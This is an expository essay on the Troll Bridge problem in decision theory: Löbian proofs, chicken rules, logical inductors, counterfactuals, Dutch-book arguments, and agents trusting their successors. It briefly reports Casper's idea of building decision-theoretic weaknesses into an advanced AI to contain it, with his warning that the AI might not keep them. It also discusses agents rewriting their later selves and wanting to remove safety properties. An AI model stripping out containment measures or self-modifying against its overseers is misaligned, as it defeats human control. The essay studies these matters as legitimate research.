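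1. Suppose that PA proves C. Then PA refutes "the agent crosses and the utility is not −10", so this sentence has probability 0. If crossing has a positive probability, its conditional expectation is therefore −10.
2. PA also proves that wading yields 0. If wading has a positive probability, its conditional expectation is 0.
3. Suppose that the agent crosses. It can't have done so because of the third line, since −10 is less than 0. So it crossed because of the first line.
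4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The conditional expectation of crossing is therefore −10, so the agent wades. It uses the first line only if PA is inconsistent, because if PA proved that the agent wouldn't cross, PA would also prove, from the first line, that the agent does.

Löb's theorem applies to this agent even though its beliefs are probabilities. Degrees of belief can escape the theorem, as we saw earlier, because they break one of the three conditions on the box. In this argument, though, the box still means "PA has a proof of", and PA satisfies all three conditions. The agent's beliefs are used only in steps 1 and 2, which require only that they give probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. This requirement is half of the property that Eisenstat proposed to stop the rich trader in five-and-ten.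 It makes the agent value the $10 correctly, but it also makes the agent believe the proof about the bridge.

The agent can be 99.99% sure that PA is consistent and still be certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, so the agent gives crossing the same probability as inconsistency, 0.0001. The bridge blows up in every case where the agent crosses, so the probability that the agent crosses and the bridge blows up is also 0.0001. Dividing this by the probability of crossing gives a conditional probability of 1.

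If it weighed the risk, it would reckon that crossing is worth 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 10 = 9.998. We can make the mistake more striking by lowering the stakes. Let the explosion cost only 0.000001 instead of 10. If q is the probability that PA is inconsistent, the risk is worth taking whenever

10 · (1 − q) − 0.000001 · q > 0,

which holds for every q below about 99.99999%. Only an agent that was almost certain of its logic's inconsistency should wade. But the proof above works in the same way with −0.000001 in place of −10, because step 3 needs only that the explosion is worse than wading. The agent concludes that crossing yields −0.000001 and gives up the 10.

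An uncertain agent doesn't have the proof-based agent's excuse for not crossing. A reader suggested that an agent confident in its consistency should cross because doing so has positive expected utility. If it survived, the reader added, it would also gain outside evidence that its logic is sound. Demski agreed that it seems the agent should cross. But when an uncertain agent finds the proof of C, it gives C probability 1, whatever it thought before.

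### Defaults, ties and limited reasoning

The proof-based agent wades if it finds no proof, which is an arbitrary detail of its program. A reader argued that the result depends on this detail, because if the agent crossed by default, crossing would no longer show that PA had proved something false. Demski answered that we can adapt the troll to also blow up the bridge when the agent acts by default. The agent would still reject crossing because of a circular argument, though we could no longer complain that it seems to control PA.

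The troll doesn't need to change for the program printed above. PA proves that wading yields 0, so the agent always stops at the fourth line or earlier and never reaches its default. The same reader proposed a more general program that goes through every possible utility from highest to lowest, including −10, and expected the proof to fail for it. Demski checked the proof and found that it still works, and the reader agreed. The agent would cross to get −10 only after failing to find a proof that wading yields 0.

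In the version with probabilities, the agent wades if its two options have equal expectations. For an agent that crosses in that case, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge after a tie as well. This matters only if the explosion is worth exactly as much as wading. If it is worth less, steps 1 and 2 give unequal expectations, so there is no tie and the original troll is enough. If both are worth 0, an agent that wades on ties proves that crossing yields 0 and therefore wades, even though crossing would have yielded 10 and could not have left it worse off than wading.

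A more serious objection is that the proof assumes the agent gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes, which no program can do. A reader observed that an agent may cross because it hasn't found the proof of C yet. Then its crossing doesn't show that it used the first line, and step 3 fails. Reading the box as "the agent's search finds a proof of" repairs step 3, but a search that covers only finitely many proofs doesn't satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem as we stated it.

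Demski replied that Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem can still apply to a limited theorem prover, though this requires further assumptions because a limited search may miss the right proof. An agent that checks every proof up to a large enough limit and respects all of them would find the proof of C, just as the limited agent in five-and-ten found its spurious proof, provided PA can verify that finding it would make C true. An agent that chooses which proofs to check by a rule of thumb might never check the right one, and would then cross because it had reasoned less.

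### Trying the bridge

If the agent occasionally crossed the bridge at random, it seems that it would soon learn that the bridge is safe. Demski replies to this proposal with another troll, which objects if the agent crosses for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea. This troll therefore objects to random crossing too.

He supports this with a series of four rules, each close to the one before. Under the first, an agent takes any action it has proved it won't take. Under the second, it takes any action to which it gives probability 0. These two rules coincide if the agent's probabilities respect logic and are 0 only for what it can disprove. Under the third, it takes any action whose probability falls below some small ε, as Garrabrant's agent did in the last section. Under the fourth, it takes each action at random with probability ε. The last two differ mainly in where the randomness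 comes from. The first two rules ensure that the agent can reason about every action without contradiction, and the last two ensure that it has some experience of every action.

So the agent now faces the bridge repeatedly. In each round, with a small probability, it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the earlier program, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or because crossing had probability 0. The proof is almost the same as before.

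1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing yields −10 in this round, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's conditional expectations are then −10 for crossing and 0 for wading, unless PA is inconsistent, in which case its probability of crossing is 0.
3. So the agent didn't cross because crossing looked better. Either it was exploring, or crossing had probability 0.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge.
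5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10 in this round.

Exploration makes the belief harder to change. Without exploration, C is true only because the agent never crosses. An exploring agent occasionally crosses, and the bridge blows up each time, as the agent expected.

Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that explores 1% of the time and otherwise never crosses will explore ten times, cross on about five of those occasions, and get −10 each time, for an average of −0.05 per round. An agent that crossed whenever it wasn't exploring would get 10 in 990 rounds, −10 in about five and 0 in about five, or 9.85 per round. Its crossings would yield about 9.9 on average, so its experience would support crossing just as strongly as the first agent's experience supports not crossing.

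The argument still assumes an agent that knows everything PA proves. Demski claims that it carries over to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross for a long time, reliably get the payoff of 10 and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. One day it would find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

He leaves out the proof, which he calls a little more complicated, so this remains a claim, though it fits the bounded theorem. Whenever the agent crosses and gets 10, the sentence "if the agent crosses today, the utility is −10" is false, so PA can't prove it if PA is sound. A Löbian theorem can therefore apply only to later days, just as Critch's result holds for all sufficiently large numbers. In a market whose prices obey logic every day, a proof already on the list would push the conditional expectation down to −10. For an ordinary logical inductor, whose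 prices only approach what logic requires, one would have to show inside PA that the prices come close enough, and that the price of crossing isn't so small that the conditional expectation can take any value. The second condition caused the trouble with the rich trader.

### Learners that don't reason about themselves

A typical reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, doesn't prove anything about its own behaviour, so it doesn't need the chicken rule. But it does need to explore. If a troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner makes an exploratory crossing, the learner may never learn to cross, because every attempt ends in an explosion.

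Demski doesn't count this as a case of Troll Bridge, because whether the learner fails depends on its starting estimate of the bridge's value. If that estimate is high enough, the learner crosses from the beginning, gets 10, and keeps crossing. An agent that reasons logically becomes certain that crossing is bad whatever its starting point. Demski would not object to an agent that stayed away because it thought PA was probably inconsistent.

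A troll could defeat every such learner by letting an agent cross only if it has crossed successfully before, which makes a first success impossible. But the learner would then do nothing wrong by giving up, since it would get hurt every time it tried the bridge.

The same distinction helps with a troll that one reader proposed, which blows up the bridge if an agent crosses and PA proves C, the statement that crossing leads to −10. Whatever the agent's program is, if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C for every agent, so the troll really will blow up anyone who crosses, and wading is right. In the two versions for a single decision, by contrast, a program that simply returns "cross", without looking for proofs or consulting probabilities, crosses safely and gets 10.

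Demski objected that the reader's troll assumes the answer to the question in dispute, because it punishes agents whose view of their options departs from what they can prove. He looks separately at each theory of choice for a kind of crossing that its own supporters would call dumb, and then asks whether an agent that follows the theory wrongly concludes that any crossing would be of that kind. He doesn't expect the situation to be common. He suggests it might arise if alien superintelligences trolled an AI that humans had built, which isn't high on his list of concerns. He treats the problem as a simple case for testing theories of counterfactuals, because it is hard to work out what they imply in complicated cases.

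### The smoking lesion

Evidential decision theory seems to go wrong for a similar reason in the smoking lesion problem, a standard example in philosophy. A genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. The agent would enjoy smoking a little and would hate to have cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, so smoking is evidence that the agent will get cancer, and an agent that chooses by conditional expectation abstains. Most people think it should smoke, because abstaining doesn't affect whether it has the lesion.

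Demski sets out how closely the bridge corresponds to this:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault in the agent | A lesion | An inconsistent logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross |
| Harm that comes from the fault | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| Why the agent holds back | Smokers tend to have the lesion | PA proves that the agent crosses only if its logic is inconsistent |

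Demski thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", partly because he is dissatisfied with the usual set-up of the smoking lesion problem. The comparison also explains why the proof-based agent and the probabilistic agent fail in the same way. Both evaluate an action by adding it to what they already know, as if they had observed themselves taking it, and working out what follows. Demski regards this as the basic idea of evidential decision theory.

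Defenders of evidential decision theory answer the smoking lesion with the tickle defence, which Casper (2020) summarises in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. The lesion works by giving you an urge to smoke, which you can notice and take into account before you decide. Your decision then tells you nothing more about the lesion, so you may as well smoke. But Casper points out that this fails when the correlation is perfect. If an infallible predictor has told you that you will smoke if and only if you have the lesion, smoking would still be decisive evidence that you have it, however well you know your own urges.

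Troll Bridge is like the second case, because PA proves that the agent crosses only if its logic is inconsistent. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against similar criticisms, but he says that his defences don't work here.

The comparison with the smoking lesion is limited, though, because the correlation there is stipulated and would exist whether or not you smoked. In Troll Bridge, the correlation between crossing and inconsistency exists only because the agent refuses to cross for any other reason. If it had crossed because crossing looked good, the bridge would have held. Someone who accepts the evidential verdict on the smoking lesion could still think that this agent's own reasoning has lost it 10 units of utility.

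### With the chicken rule and without it

Every version of the problem uses some form of chicken rule, explicit or implicit. If we remove the rule from the probabilistic agent, so that it wades when its probability of crossing is 0, it refuses to cross any bridge, even one with no troll, however large the reward on the other side. This follows from the same Löbian argument that showed why proof-based agents need the rule.

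If we put the rule back, PA no longer proves that the agent won't cross, and the agent can use an ordinary bridge. But the rule also makes it consistent with PA that the agent crosses for no good reason. On the troll's bridge, Löb's theorem rules out every other way it could cross, so PA proves that if the agent crosses, it does so because of the rule, even though the agent never actually uses the rule.

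Demski calls this a catch-22. One could abandon the chicken rule as ineffective, but spurious proofs are a much more common problem than trolls, so one would need another way to block them, perhaps a full theory of counterfactuals for logic. Choosing by proof length doesn't provide one. Demski thinks that method generalises the chicken rule, and Eisenstat built the original example to refute the method. One could also decide that Troll Bridge is too hard and accept that agents will be vulnerable to it.

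Casper illustrates the dilemma with an agent that obeys any proof, in its own logic, that it will take some action. For this agent, a proof that it will take an action makes it take that action. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so someone can make the agent do anything by showing it a suitable proof. Casper adds that proofs for two incompatible actions produce no contradiction, because the agent can't obey both and the argument works only for the one it meets first.

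An agent that is willing to defy the proof runs into the Troll Bridge problem. In Casper's version, wading is worth 0, a safe crossing is worth 1, and an explosion is worth a negative amount b. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has a positive expected value. Casper sketches the same Löbian argument and concludes that the agent stays off the bridge even if b is −0.0001 and its prior probability of an explosion is 0.0001, which would make crossing worth about 0.9999. He lists both failures among the weaknesses that designers might deliberately give an advanced AI system to contain it, since they would rarely matter in ordinary use, but he warns that the system might not keep them.

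His two cases are not symmetrical. Obeying proofs about one's own actions leads to trouble by Löb's theorem alone, while defying them leads to trouble only with a further assumption, which Casper states explicitly. The agent must accept that if X would lead to Y, and X is true, then Y is true, even while it supposes that its logic has proved that crossing ends in an explosion. Demski's agents satisfy this assumption automatically, because they derive the consequences of an action from proofs or conditional probabilities. An agent that formed its counterfactual expectations in some other way could keep the chicken rule without the Löbian argument applying to it.

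## Answers to Troll Bridge since 2018

Let C again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then the utility is −10". The argument against crossing shows that a proof of C would make C true, because an agent that had the proof would cross only for a bad reason. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C. An answer to Troll Bridge has to either reject some part of this argument or defend the agent's refusal to cross.

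### Accepting the argument

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* accept its argument and defend the agent's refusal to cross. The simplest version of their defence is that crossing would show that the agent is inconsistent. Demski compared this reasoning to refusing a good chess move because only bad players make it.

The reader who had offered the plain version replied with the example of a chess player whose moves are chosen by a vote among three subroutines of unknown weight. Timmy likes to move big pieces, Johnny plays good chess, and Spike tries to win, taking the other two into account. Moves A and B both begin a gambit that wins 80% of the time if Johnny plays it out alone, and move C wins 75% of the time. Timmy gives no support to A, a little to B and a lot to C. If B wins the vote, Timmy's vote probably carries a lot of weight, in which case he will ruin the gambit later. Spike should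 therefore support A and oppose B, although Johnny likes them equally. Demski accepted this kind of inference in chess, but he still thinks that an agent that can take risks reasons in a circle at the bridge.

The same reader denied that the agent treats PA's consistency as something it controls. In the reader's analogy, a man who jumps off a roof only when he has a false proof that jumping is wise reveals his insanity by jumping but does not cause it. Demski answered that the agent picks its action by looking at what each action implies, so it behaves as if it controlled whatever its actions reveal. The reader then suggested adding a causal order to logic, so that the agent could ignore proofs that run from an action back to its causes. This would remove the inference from crossing to PA's inconsistency, but it requires an account of which mathematical facts cause which. Eisenstat had blamed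 the same backward inference in his original example and had no such account either.

Suppose the bridge is safe exactly if PA proves that it is safe. Even under a ban on backward inferences, the agent can conclude that it is safe. The ban also forbids the argument "If I cross, I must have proved that it's safe, so it is safe", which sounds sane, but the agent doesn't need it. PA proves that if the bridge is provably safe, it is safe, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that it is safe, without any mention of what the agent does.

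### Blaming the logic

One sceptic tried to show that the proof misuses Löb's theorem by using the same reasoning to prove that crossing implies 1 = 2. Suppose that the agent crosses and that PA proves "if the agent crosses, then 1 = 2". Then PA is inconsistent, so 1 = 2, and the conclusion follows by Löb's theorem. This argument fails because an inconsistent PA would prove that 1 = 2 without making it true. The original proof avoids this error because the troll does blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

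The sceptic concluded that we are not allowed to reason from any assumption that would make PA inconsistent. Demski replied that this rule would require a very nonstandard logic. For example, the usual proof that a sentence implies its own double negation assumes the sentence and then also assumes its negation.

Another reader proposed to reason as a sensible person might, "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross," and then stop thinking about it. This rejects the assumption that the agent finds the proof of C. Demski asked how the agent decides when to stop. If it stops because of the Löbian proof, it has already found the proof. Stopping early doesn't work either, because the agent's early beliefs are poor. The proof is short, so an agent that thinks long enough to have reasonable beliefs may well have found it.

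The reader then suggested letting the agent restore its earlier beliefs whenever it regrets a line of thought. Demski gave a case where this fails. A predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises it is doing so. An agent that realises this and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, and the predictor punishes it anyway.

A variant of the logical induction algorithm breaks the link between proof and belief more exactly by limiting how much each trader can bet. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof of C means a guaranteed profit for anyone who buys C, so a trader can place an enormous bet and push the price up. The agent then believes C and stays off the bridge. With limited bets, the price of C can stay low even after a proof appears, and the agent may cross because crossing still looks good. PA can no longer show that a proof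 of C would make C true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and no proof of C need ever appear.

Demski grants in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that looser reasoning of this kind can block the proof, but calls it unprincipled. Suppose the agent sells a contract for 95 cents that pays $1 if a proven sentence is true. Anyone with the proof can buy the contract and collect $1, so the agent loses 5 cents for nothing. Raising the price to $1 improves the agent's beliefs, and better beliefs should not lead to worse decisions. At the bridge, though, the improvement leaves the agent 10 worse off. Demski knows of no principle about belief that favours the looser price, so the agent would be making an exception just for the troll.

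His reply does not show that an agent needs to respect logic. In the discussion below the post, he said he wouldn't call an agent defective for failing to do so, and that he had no decision problem in which such an agent would do badly. He thinks a theory of choice tells us less if it leaves out logical reasoning, because such reasoning is an important part of being rational.

This leaves room for learners that don't respect logic. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of its environment. Demski finds it plausible that such an agent would learn to cross the bridge, because it would eventually drop any hypothesis that kept it from crossing. But he doesn't know how to pose an interesting version of the problem for it, and even if the agent succeeded, that might not explain what the correct reasoning is. Kosoy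 suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian modal logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

Reflective oracles, the imaginary machines that answer questions about programs that consult them, also lack the step from proof to belief. Suppose an agent asks the oracle what to expect from each action, including actions of probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge if the oracle gave crossing a probability of 0. If the oracle gives crossing probability 1, the bridge is safe, crossing is worth 10, and the agent crosses as predicted. If the oracle gives it probability 0, crossing would end in an explosion, and the agent wades as predicted. Both sets of answers are consistent, so the agent fails only if its oracle happens to give the second set, whereas an agent that respects logic refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

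### Counterfactuals that need not obey proofs

Eisenstat first presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense, in which an agent chooses by some kind of counterfactual expectations, whether or not these follow physical causes. Demski was unpersuaded for a long time because nobody could say which counterfactuals about logic are correct. He gradually realized that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to specify the correct ones.

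The laws of probability don't tell you how likely it is to rain tomorrow. They only require your probabilities to fit together, for instance that those of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Mathematicians could work out these laws without first agreeing on the right probability for anything. On the subjective theory of counterfactuals, an agent may likewise hold almost any beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently, provided that they satisfy a few axioms. Write B ⇝ A for "if B were the case, A would be the case". The main axiom is:

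**If B ⇝ A, and B is the case, then A is the case.**

A counterfactual therefore has to be right whenever its condition B comes true. If B is an action, the agent can test the counterfactual by taking that action.

Under the axiom, B ⇝ A implies the ordinary "if B then A" but is not implied by it, and this lets the agent cross. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses. C is an ordinary "if … then" sentence, so a proof of it does not force a low expectation for crossing, and the agent may still believe that it would get 10 if it were to cross. It may then have crossed because crossing looked good, in which case the troll leaves the bridge alone. PA can therefore no longer derive C from the supposition that PA proves C, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The theory also doesn't need a chicken rule, because calculating a counterfactual expectation does not involve dividing by the probability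 of the action.

Beliefs about impossible situations may not obey any laws. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* takes up this question for functional decision theory, which asks what would happen if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. Most people don't know which algorithm describes their own choices. For them, "if my algorithm were to choose a" can mean that they would have had a different algorithm, which is possible. The agent at the bridge can't read the phrase this way because it knows its own code, and Kocurek grants that artificial agents may be in that position.

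Kocurek then answers Wolfgang Schwarz's objection that if we suppose A and not-A are both true, each has probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the "not" that the agent uses from the "not" that we use when we state the laws of probability. Under an impossible supposition, the agent's "not" may change its meaning while ours stays fixed, so the probabilities still obey our laws. The agent at the bridge could therefore coherently keep an expectation of 10 after a proof of C, but it still needs a reason to hold that expectation rather than another.

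Experience might supply the reason, but Demski found that the subjective theory can prevent an agent from learning. He uses a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the big box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Two hypotheses compete inside the agent:

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis (the choice can't affect the boxes) | 10p | 1 + 10p |
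| Logical hypothesis (the prediction matches the choice) | 10 | 1 |

Here p is the agent's probability of taking one box. If p is 0.5, one box is worth 5 and two boxes are worth 6 under the physical hypothesis. The logical hypothesis correctly predicts the payoff of whichever choice the agent makes, so it ought to win. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets 10. By the axiom, its counterfactual for one box moves to 10. But most of the market's money still backs the physical hypothesis, so the counterfactual for two boxes moves to 11, since the agent now thinks the $10 was already there. A trader who bet that two boxes would have yielded 1 has probably lost that money permanently.

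In five-and-ten, the rich trader survived because the market cancelled its bets about the bill the agent didn't take. Here, the market settles bets about the rejected choice according to the prevailing opinion, which is wrong. Eisenstat argued at one point that the agent's view could be reasonable, because the predictor might reward one-boxing only when the agent does it as an experiment. No experiment could rule this out. Demski replied that a learning rule that protects such suspicions forever would also stop an agent from learning which bill is worth more by trying both.

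### Betting against the difference

Demski's main objection to the subjective theory is that a bookie can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. His first version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or flee, and waits for you in the predicted place. A causal decision theorist ends up choosing each option with probability 0.5. Since Death's position is already fixed, they give themselves a 50% chance of survival whichever they choose, although conditional on either choice they are sure to die.

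1. While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts.
2. Just after the choice, before any news arrives, the bookie offers 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if the agent survives. The agent has now made its choice, so it reasons from its conditional probabilities, sees no chance of survival, and accepts.
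3. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

The agent can foresee the second offer, but the bookie will make that offer in any case, so refusing the side bet gains nothing.

A commenter doubted that this works in general. Suppose the agent can go left for 0 or right for −10, and a cosmic ray might hit it, forcing it right and losing it a further 1,000. Its conditional expectation for going right is about −1,010, because it would almost never go right without a ray. Its counterfactual expectation is about −10. To profit from the difference, the bookie might offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But going right would then be worth 12 − 1 − 10 = 1, making it the best action, so it would no longer be evidence of a ray.

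Demski answered that the bets should be too small to change the choice, and that the bookie should sell a contract before the decision and buy it back during the decision. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth for a contract that pays 2 if the agent goes right and has been hit by a ray, which is worth two millionths. As it decides to go left, the agent assumes that it will go left, so the contract looks worthless, and it sells the contract back for a tenth of a millionth. It has lost nine-tenths of a millionth.

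He later generalised this. In the Newcomb's problem above, suppose that the agent gives itself a 10% chance of taking one box. By the physical hypothesis, its counterfactual expectation for one box is 10 × 0.1 = 1, while its conditional expectation is 10. Before the choice, the bookie offers to sell the agent a contract for 0.2. The contract pays the agent's winnings minus 1 if it takes one box, and is void otherwise. The agent values it at 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, so it buys. During the choice, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for 0.1. The contract is now worth nothing to the agent, because it expects to win only 1 if it takes one box, and the contract is void if it takes two. So it sells, and has lost 0.1 whichever choice it makes. The bookie doesn't need to know what the agent will do, and uses only numbers that the agent also knows.

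The argument depends on several assumptions, and critics have attacked most of them.

- **The agent must give the action a positive probability.** An agent that follows a fixed rule might know that it will take two boxes, and then nobody can exploit its opinion about one box. Demski concedes this. The possible loss also shrinks with the probability of the action, so a large difference does little harm when the action is very unlikely. But he thinks that a theory of choice should advise agents who don't yet know what they will do, and agents with limited time to think usually don't.
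- **The bets must not affect the choice.** One reader thought that holding the contract might change what the agent later does, in which case the argument only limits how far the two expectations can differ. Demski's remedy is to make all the payments a thousand times smaller.
- **The agent must be able to choose the action in question.** Some agents take a rare action only because an exploration rule forces it on them. Such an agent sells the contract as part of the action it intends. When the rule overrides its intention, it still holds the contract and collects, so it doesn't lose in every case. Demski's answer is that causal decision theory still recommends the losing trade, and that we should judge a theory by its advice.

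Demski himself asked how much weight such arguments deserve. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar conclusion with a simpler case in *Extracting money from causal decision theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would leave, and her predictions are 75% accurate. At least one box holds money, so a causal decision theorist thinks one of them is at least 50% likely to hold it, and will pay $1 for an expected return of at least $1.50. But the box the buyer takes holds money only 25% of the time, so the seller makes 25 cents per sale on average. The paper extends the case to a series of offers in which the buyer is certain to lose money.

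Eisenstat eventually accepted Demski's argument. If it is right, the freedom that let the agent cross the bridge can also make it lose money. The simplest way to prevent this is to calculate counterfactual expectations from conditional ones. But that brings back evidential decision theory, and an agent that follows it wades instead of crossing the bridge.

### Agreement in fact, disagreement under a supposition

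Demski proposed in 2021 that the two expectations should agree in situations that actually arise but may differ under a supposition. The bookie can exploit a difference only in situations that actually arise, but the Löbian argument relies on what the agent would expect under the supposition that PA proves C.

He gives a simple case showing that this is possible. Let the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations both be 10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and let it choose by the counterfactual ones. If PA proves C, its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10. The agent may then cross because crossing looks good, and it gets 10. The argument for C therefore fails. Without a proof of C, nothing lowers the actual conditional expectation below 10, so the two expectations in fact remain equal.

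In this example, the expectations agree because Demski set them to the same numbers. A theory would have to explain why they agree in general. He wanted constraints that make counterfactual and conditional expectations approach each other as the agent gets good feedback, but don't force the agent to lower its counterfactual expectation whenever it finds a proof. He had not constructed such a theory, although he thought the ideas had a high chance of basically solving the problem of counterfactuals.

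One of Demski's suggestions is a new kind of conditional bet. Traders normally bet on "the crossing is safe, given that the agent crosses" by combining contracts on "the agent crosses and is safe" and "the agent doesn't cross". A proof of C makes the first contract worthless, so the conditional probability of a safe crossing falls to 0. Demski proposes that the market trade the conditional bet as a separate contract, which pays if the agent crosses safely and returns the stake if the agent doesn't cross. If crossings never went wrong, the price of this contract could stay high despite a proof of C.

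In the repeated Newcomb's problem, refunds would help the right hypothesis. The trader who expects 10 from one box and 1 from two would be right about the choice the agent makes and would get its stake back on the other. But refunds also protected the rich trader in five-and-ten, so the agent still needs some reason to try actions that look worse. Demski wants it to experiment when the information is worth the expected loss, without a rule that forces it to explore. Proving that this is enough would require assuming that no action leads to permanent disaster, or at least that the agent believes so.

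Adopting the new bets would also mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B) / P(B). Some philosophers deny that it defines conditional probability, but Demski has not seen any of them reject it where P(B) is positive. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat tried to work out the details but could not do so quickly.

One reader objected that, under the supposition, the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, is about to cross, and still expects 10, and that an agent that ignores conclusive evidence here might do so elsewhere. Demski called this "precisely the sacrifice I'm making in order to solve Troll Bridge", and argued that any solution needs something similar, because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will refuse to cross. He thinks an agent should learn its counterfactuals from experience, for instance by crossing many similar bridges.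 If the agent works as he hopes, it never finds a proof of C, so its expectations disagree with a proof only under a supposition.

### Rebuilding the troll

The same reader tried to construct a troll for this theory. Because Demski requires counterfactuals to match reality, the reader counted crossing with wrong counterfactuals as crossing for a bad reason. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses because it expects 10. The reader inferred that this expectation is wrong, that the troll blows up the bridge, and that C is therefore true. Demski objected that the expectation is wrong only if crossing really yields −10. A proof that it does is not enough, and the argument was supposed to establish that it does. The reader withdrew the step. Demski said that if the proof had worked, he would have had to abandon his theory or accept that such an agent should stay off the bridge.

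A troll that compares the two expectations directly avoids the gap. This troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when its counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing differ, or when the conditional expectation is undefined.

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent respects logic, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, or is undefined because crossing has probability 0.
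3. The agent chooses by counterfactual expectations and expects 0 from wading. It crossed, so its counterfactual expectation for crossing was at least 0.
4. The two expectations differ, or the conditional one is undefined, so the troll blows up the bridge.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

Demski considered a troll like this and did not count it against his theory. In his view, it punishes anyone who doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and those who do stay off the bridge. Nobody should cross, so the case lacks the sense he requires of a real Troll Bridge, that the agent "could just cross, and all would be well". The troll also breaks his rule that a reason for crossing counts as bad only if the theory's own supporters would call it bad. It treats a higher counterfactual expectation as a bad reason to cross, but his theory recommends crossing for that reason.

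The first part of this defence depends on what the troll checks. If it looks only for two expectations that disagree, a program that just returns "cross" has no expectations to compare and gets 10, as it does at the original bridge. The defence then depends on judging the agent's reason to be a good one. Some supporters of proof-based agents argue the same way about the first troll. They think the agent can control whether PA is consistent, so they don't accept that its reason for crossing is bad, and they call the problem unfair.

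## Trusting a successor's actions, 2017 to 2026

### Good beliefs and unwelcome choices

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors concerns beliefs, but an agent can agree with everything its later self will believe and still want that self to act differently. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend refusing. You make no mistake about the coin before or after the toss, but beforehand you would have committed your later self to paying if you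 could.

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first agent does not prefer to do so. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a tiling theorem has to show that for every action that rewrites the agent, some action that leaves it unchanged has at least as high an expected utility. Causal decision theory fails this test, because an agent that expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one if the change came before the prediction.

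This test is easier than the one proof-based agents failed. A proof-based agent won't build a successor it knows too little about. In this test, the later self will exist anyway, and the agent interferes only if it expects to gain. An agent with no opinion about its later self therefore passes. So does an agent that values rewriting itself and leaving itself alone exactly equally, although it might do either.

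Demski and colleagues want such theorems because a safety property is of little use if the system that has it wants to remove it. They hope the same definition will eventually cover people who rely on AI systems, and AI systems that don't interfere when people modify them. They say the theorems are a long way from giving practical advice on any of this.

### A logical inductor against a fixed program

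LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, lists two from the summer of 2018 on agents that use probabilities, both by a researcher who posts as Diffractor. The June post presents a theorem of Eisenstat's. Every day the agent chooses 0 or 1. Its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of choices, and later choices matter less and less. Using a logical inductor's expectations, the agent compares the utility of choosing 0 with that of choosing 1, keeping its past choices and whatever it will choose afterwards the same in both cases, and takes the better option. The theorem rescales utility each day, since otherwise the difference in utility between the two options would shrink to zero and the result would be trivial.

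Let B be any program that can quickly write out a list of choices. Under one further assumption, the agent in the long run expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by letting B choose for a fixed number of steps and then taking over again.

1. Handing a single choice to B can't look better, because B will pick 0 or 1 and the agent already takes whichever looks better.
2. Suppose the agent prefers its own choices to k choices by B. Consider the agent after B has made those k choices. By step 1, it would then rather make the next choice itself than leave that one to B as well.
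3. A logical inductor's expectation today agrees, in the long run, with the expectation it thinks it will have later. So today's agent also values k choices by B at least as highly as k + 1.
4. It therefore prefers its own choices to k + 1 choices by B, and the argument repeats.

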